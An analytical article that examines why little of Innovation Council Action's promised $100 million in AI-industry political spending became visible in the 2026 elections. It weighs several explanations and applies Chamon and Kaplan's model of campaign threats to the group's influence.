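The claim is weak. If Fairshake had backed the same 74 favorites and picked by coin toss in the other 18 races, it could have expected to win 83 of 92, or 90 percent. By White's count, it won 84. A group that backs enough safe candidates will have an impressive record even if its ads never change a vote.

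Counting dollars instead of races makes it harder to hide expensive defeats. But neither measure shows whether the money changed anything, since a candidate who lost narrowly may have lost badly without the group's help. In polls, few voters ranked AI as their top issue. Just before the vote, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) concluded in *Was this the AI election?* that no candidate could credibly say they had won or lost because of AI.

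A win rate also doesn't measure how a group's spending affects politicians it hasn't opposed in an election. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress depended on lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that its losses in 2026 have weakened that fear. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, so lawmakers have some reason to take it seriously. Budowich promised in March to hold Trump's opponents on AI to account, but his group has not yet run an ad against any lawmaker.

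## Why is so little of the $100 million visible?

The most likely explanation is that Innovation Council Action raised far less than $100 million, though this is an inference because the group has published no accounts. Other explanations may be partly true. The group may have saved money for later or spent some on work that leaves few records. Donors may have preferred other groups, and AI may have become too unpopular to campaign for openly. Budowich may have expected the announcement to influence lawmakers by itself.

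### The money never arrived

If donors never gave the money, the group would probably have acted much as it did in 2026, when it hired a few people, posted videos, sponsored an event and stayed out of elections. Its spokesperson would also have had a good reason to give no figures when Transformer asked about the closed PAC.

The group's failure to campaign in the races it had promised to enter suggests that it doesn't have $100 million. With that much money, it would have had to keep choosing to stay out from March to November, whereas with $5 million it would have had little choice. No donor has come forward either, but that means little because the group keeps its donors secret.

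The group raised some money, since it had an office in Washington and several staff. At a rough guess, a few million dollars a year would cover everything it is known to have done, so it probably fell far short of its target.

The AI industry had money to give. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. Another $100 million would have increased that total by more than half, and Budowich was asking for it from a small circle of donors who had already funded other AI groups.

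The group's 2026 tax return should settle the question. Until then, a shortfall fits the evidence best because it requires the fewest assumptions about why a rich group would break such a public promise.

### Waiting for November, or for 2028

If the group was saving its money for the general election, as Transformer suggested in June, it should have spent heavily in the autumn.

MAGA Inc. held much of its money until the end of the campaign. The super PAC began 2026 with $304 million and spent $170.7 million between October 15 and November 23, according to its post-election report, *FEC Form 3X* (2026). *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) put the super PAC's total spending at about $471 million. It had $3.5 million left. Budowich and Charles Gantt both had ties to MAGA Inc., so people close to Innovation Council Action knew how to hold money back for the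 end of a campaign, and waiting was a reasonable plan in June.

But nobody has found a similar burst of spending by Innovation Council Action. Any last-minute gift to the super PAC MAGA Inc. would have been less than a tenth of the pledge, because MAGA Inc. took in only $9.9 million from all donors during the 40 days its report covers. The group could have made a late gift to another committee, but there is no sign of one.

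A nonprofit can also keep its money after an election. The *New York Times* reported, in an article Hashim cited, that Chris Applegate, one of the group's directors, "oversees" JD Vance's relationships with donors. If Vance runs for president in 2028, a pro-AI group with money saved could be useful to him. This is speculation based on one director's other job, and the group has announced no plans for 2028. If the group does save the money, its 2026 tax return will show a large year-end balance.

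### Work that leaves little trace

The group may have spent money on influencers, research or grants to other nonprofits, none of which would appear in election records. If so, outsiders should have noticed some of the work before they could see the group's accounts.

Some of the group's activity was visible on X. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. Innovation Council Action was among the most vocal. The attacks surged after September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a thread that quickly passed 170 million views. Johnston wrote the analysis for Model Republic, which is published by an advocacy group on the other side of the argument, but he acknowledged that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry.

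Posting on X is almost free, so this activity is weak evidence of the group's budget. Paid promotion costs more, and in November Model Republic found signs that somebody had paid for articles and for the influencers who shared them. The website Trending Politics had categorized four of its five articles in the campaigns as sponsored. But Model Republic did not establish that Innovation Council Action was the client.

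Quiet work of this kind could easily account for a few million dollars, but it is a poor explanation for most of $100 million unless the group made very large grants to other nonprofits. Outsiders could not check for such grants before 2027. Hidden spending would also have been a poor way to reward or punish lawmakers, which Budowich had promised to do.

### Donors had other places to give

Budowich was competing for donors with Leading the Future and his own former super PAC. The donors most likely to support him gave heavily to those groups while he was raising money, as would be expected if he lost that competition.

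MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, including $25 million from Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Leading the Future and its affiliates entered 2026 with $49.6 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Donors kept giving after Innovation Council Action's launch, and MAGA Inc. took in $170.3 million between January 1 and November 23, 2026.

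MAGA Inc. also offered donors a more direct way to please the president. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports that Trump said of the super PAC's funds, "This is my money that I control", and notes that the law prohibits him from controlling them. It also found that the super PAC had repeatedly received large donations from people and companies that wanted favorable treatment from the administration or had recently received it. That doesn't prove that anyone bought a favor, but it suggests why a donor who wanted Trump's gratitude might give to MAGA Inc. before giving to a new group that only promoted his policies.

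The Brennan Center found that MAGA Inc. raised 96 percent of its money from people and organizations that gave at least $1 million. If Budowich was relying on donations that large for Innovation Council Action, four or five refusals might have cost him much of his budget.

This evidence is all circumstantial. The Brockmans supported both MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future, so a gift to one group did not rule out a gift to another, and an anonymous gift to Innovation Council Action would not be visible. Competition for donors might explain a fundraising shortfall, but it does not show that there was one.

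### AI became a liability

Public hostility might have persuaded a group with money to keep quiet. The hostility itself is well documented, especially towards data centers.

In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent of Americans were concerned that data centers would raise electricity costs. Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data center in their community. *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), an NPR story published by MPR News, reported these results without the sample size. Roughly 9 in 10 Democrats and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted more government involvement in AI, according to *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*, an Associated Press article in Broadband Breakfast. Trump was asking for less regulation, so his position was unpopular even in his own party.

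Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million from January through August on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate, according to NPR's analysis of figures from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads. Ads supporting Republicans accounted for over $22 million and ads supporting Democrats for more than $21 million. The two parties largely made the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks and drive up electricity bills. NPR found only a handful of mentions in January, but 62 in June and about 164 in August.

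The totals overstate spending on the issue because they include the full cost of ads that may have mentioned data centers only briefly. Most of the money, about $32 million, went to ads in races for governor. A politician could accept the AI industry's help and still campaign against data centers. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, promised in an ad to protect families from "data centers that jack up utility rates". A PAC supporting him paid more than $2.5 million to air it.

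Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, championed data centers as lieutenant governor. He later introduced a bill to protect households from higher electricity rates, but supporters of his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, spent millions of dollars on ads calling Husted "the face of data centers." Before Husted lost, the Republican committee that works to elect senators warned the technology industry in a memo that his defeat would make politicians across the country wary of data centers.

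Local votes on November 3 went against data centers in 40 of 41 cases across 10 states, by CNBC's count. A measure usually reaches the ballot where residents are already angry, so these votes were not a random sample.

AI's unpopularity explains other groups' behavior better than Innovation Council Action's. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The big AI super PACs spent heavily in the primaries and then mostly avoided contested races in the autumn, while Innovation Council Action never began such spending. Gantt closed its related super PAC in April, well before the surge in data center ads, and Leading the Future later spent millions of dollars in New York.

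Public hostility should also make a dark-money group more attractive to donors, because they can pay for ads without being named. Hostility could have discouraged the group from entering late, in the autumn, when some Republicans might not have wanted its help, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### The announcement as a threat

A group can sometimes influence politicians without spending anything. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models mathematically how this could work. It tries to explain why industries give politicians so little compared with the value of the policies they receive. The American sugar industry, for example, gained more than $1 billion from federal support in 1998, but its PACs contributed only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle.

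In most earlier models, an interest group pays a candidate for support and the opponent doesn't matter. Chamon and Kaplan let the group base its offer on what both candidates do. Suppose it offers $2,000 to a candidate if she supports its policy and threatens to give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses. By agreeing, she gains $2,000 and prevents her opponent from gaining $10,000. The offer can therefore buy as much support as an ordinary contribution of $12,000, but public records show only the $2,000 and not the threat.

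The group can also use the same money to threaten many politicians at once. The 17 sugar PACs had $800,000 in reserve. If they could have threatened each of the 435 House members with all of it, the threats would have totaled $348 million. Contribution limits made the realistic total much smaller. Eleven of the PACs had enough money to give an opponent the legal maximum of $10,000, so each House winner faced a possible $110,000 in opposing contributions. Across all the races, that came to about $48 million, still 40 times what the PACs actually gave in House races.

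These limits do not apply to independent ads. Chamon and Kaplan therefore predicted that court decisions in 2010, which allowed unlimited spending on such ads, would increase interest groups' influence. Large groups might even spend less than before, because the threat of spending alone could be enough.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on contributions in House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave to both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, as the model predicts. They also gave more to candidates who won easily than to candidates in close races. This pattern is consistent with hidden threats, but the data don't show anyone making one. A PAC might also give to a safe winner to get a meeting later. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document.

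### A worked example

In a simple model, a lawmaker yields if the chance of being targeted, multiplied by the expected damage, is greater than what they would lose by yielding. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 100 lawmakers are undecided about a bill. A group says it has $100 million, which is enough for campaigns against 20 of them at $5 million each. Each campaign would reduce its target's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Voting for the bill would annoy some voters and reduce a lawmaker's chance by 2 points.

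If all 100 lawmakers defy the group and it picks 20 of them at random, each has a 20 percent chance of being a target. A target loses 20 points, so the expected loss from defying is 4 points. Yielding loses only 2, so a lawmaker who believes the threat does better to yield. If everyone yields, the group gets 100 votes without spending its $100 million, whereas attacking all 100 lawmakers would have cost $500 million.

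The result changes if lawmakers doubt that the group has the money or will use it.

| Lawmakers' estimate of the chance that the group will carry out its threat | Chance of being targeted | Expected damage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 4 points | Yield |
| 50% | 10% | 2 points | No difference |
| 25% | 5% | 1 point | Defy the group |

Unspent money doesn't always weaken a threat. If every lawmaker has yielded, the group has nobody to attack, and the unspent money is a sign of success. The threat weakens when lawmakers openly defy the group and nothing happens to them, because other lawmakers then have a reason to take the threat less seriously.

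If voters' hostility to AI also raises the loss from yielding from 2 points to 5, even the fully believed threat fails, because its expected damage is only 4. The anger over data centers in 2026 may therefore have made any threat from the AI industry less effective, whether or not it reduced the industry's spending.

### Who had reason to be afraid?

Budowich's promise in March that the group would "hold accountable" policymakers who did not stand with Trump was a threat in this sense. It cost almost nothing to make, and lawmakers had some reason to take it seriously at first because he had helped run a very expensive presidential campaign. But there is no evidence that he planned only to make a threat, and the talk of scorecards and a super PAC suggests that he meant to do more.

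Chamon and Kaplan's model also fits the group badly. They assume candidates know how much an interest group can spend, but Innovation Council Action has never shown that it has $100 million. They also assume the group cares about its policy and not about which party wins. A pro-Trump group could hardly threaten a Republican with support for a Democrat in November, and it would have little power over Democrats who expected it to oppose them whatever they did.

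That left Republican primaries, where a group can punish a disloyal member without risking the seat. Chamon and Kaplan note that punishment often happens there, though their model does not cover primaries. The group made no known attack in the 2026 primaries, so its threat against House Republicans became much weaker until the next ones in 2028.

By contrast, the crypto super PAC Fairshake had to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections before it could expect lawmakers to take its remaining money as a serious warning. Part of the aim, as Sledge described, was to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules. The stablecoin bill followed, though the timing alone doesn't prove that fear changed any votes.

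Carrying out a threat can also backfire. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Alex Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and argued that the backlash brought Bores close to winning. This is a partisan reading, since Calvin opposes Leading the Future, and heavy spending by Bores's allies may also have helped him. But if other politicians accept Calvin's account, they will expect less damage from an attack.

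### Doug Fiefia

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked at Google, tested how risky it was to defy the White House on AI. His bill, HB 286, would have required developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety and child protection plans. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

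The administration helped block the bill, according to an Associated Press report in 2News' *Election 2026 Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fiefia still made AI regulation central to his state Senate campaign and criticized the money that AI super PACs and technology billionaires were putting into politics. On June 23 he defeated the incumbent, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary, according to KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026).

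Fiefia's victory shows that a Republican could defy Trump on AI and survive a primary, but not that he won because of AI. McCay blamed his loss on the prices of gas, food and housing, and said in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) that dozens of incumbents in Republican states had recently lost primaries. Two other prominent Republican legislators in Utah lost the same night, including the Senate president, whose position on a proposed data center had angered voters. A commentator in KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* gave much of the credit to strong challengers, including Fiefia.

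Fiefia's case is also an imperfect test of Innovation Council Action's threat, because the White House sent its letter before the group launched and Budowich had talked mainly about Congress. But Fiefia was an obvious target for a group that opposed state AI laws, and a state primary would have been a cheap place to make an example of someone. There is no sign that the group tried, so any Republican who was watching would have had less reason to fear it afterwards.

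No lawmaker is publicly known to have changed course because of Innovation Council Action. AI bills stalled in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri, but the Associated Press attributed this to resistance from the Trump administration. The group may have persuaded someone in private, since few politicians would admit to giving in to a threat, but there is no evidence that the White House needed the group's money to stop these bills.
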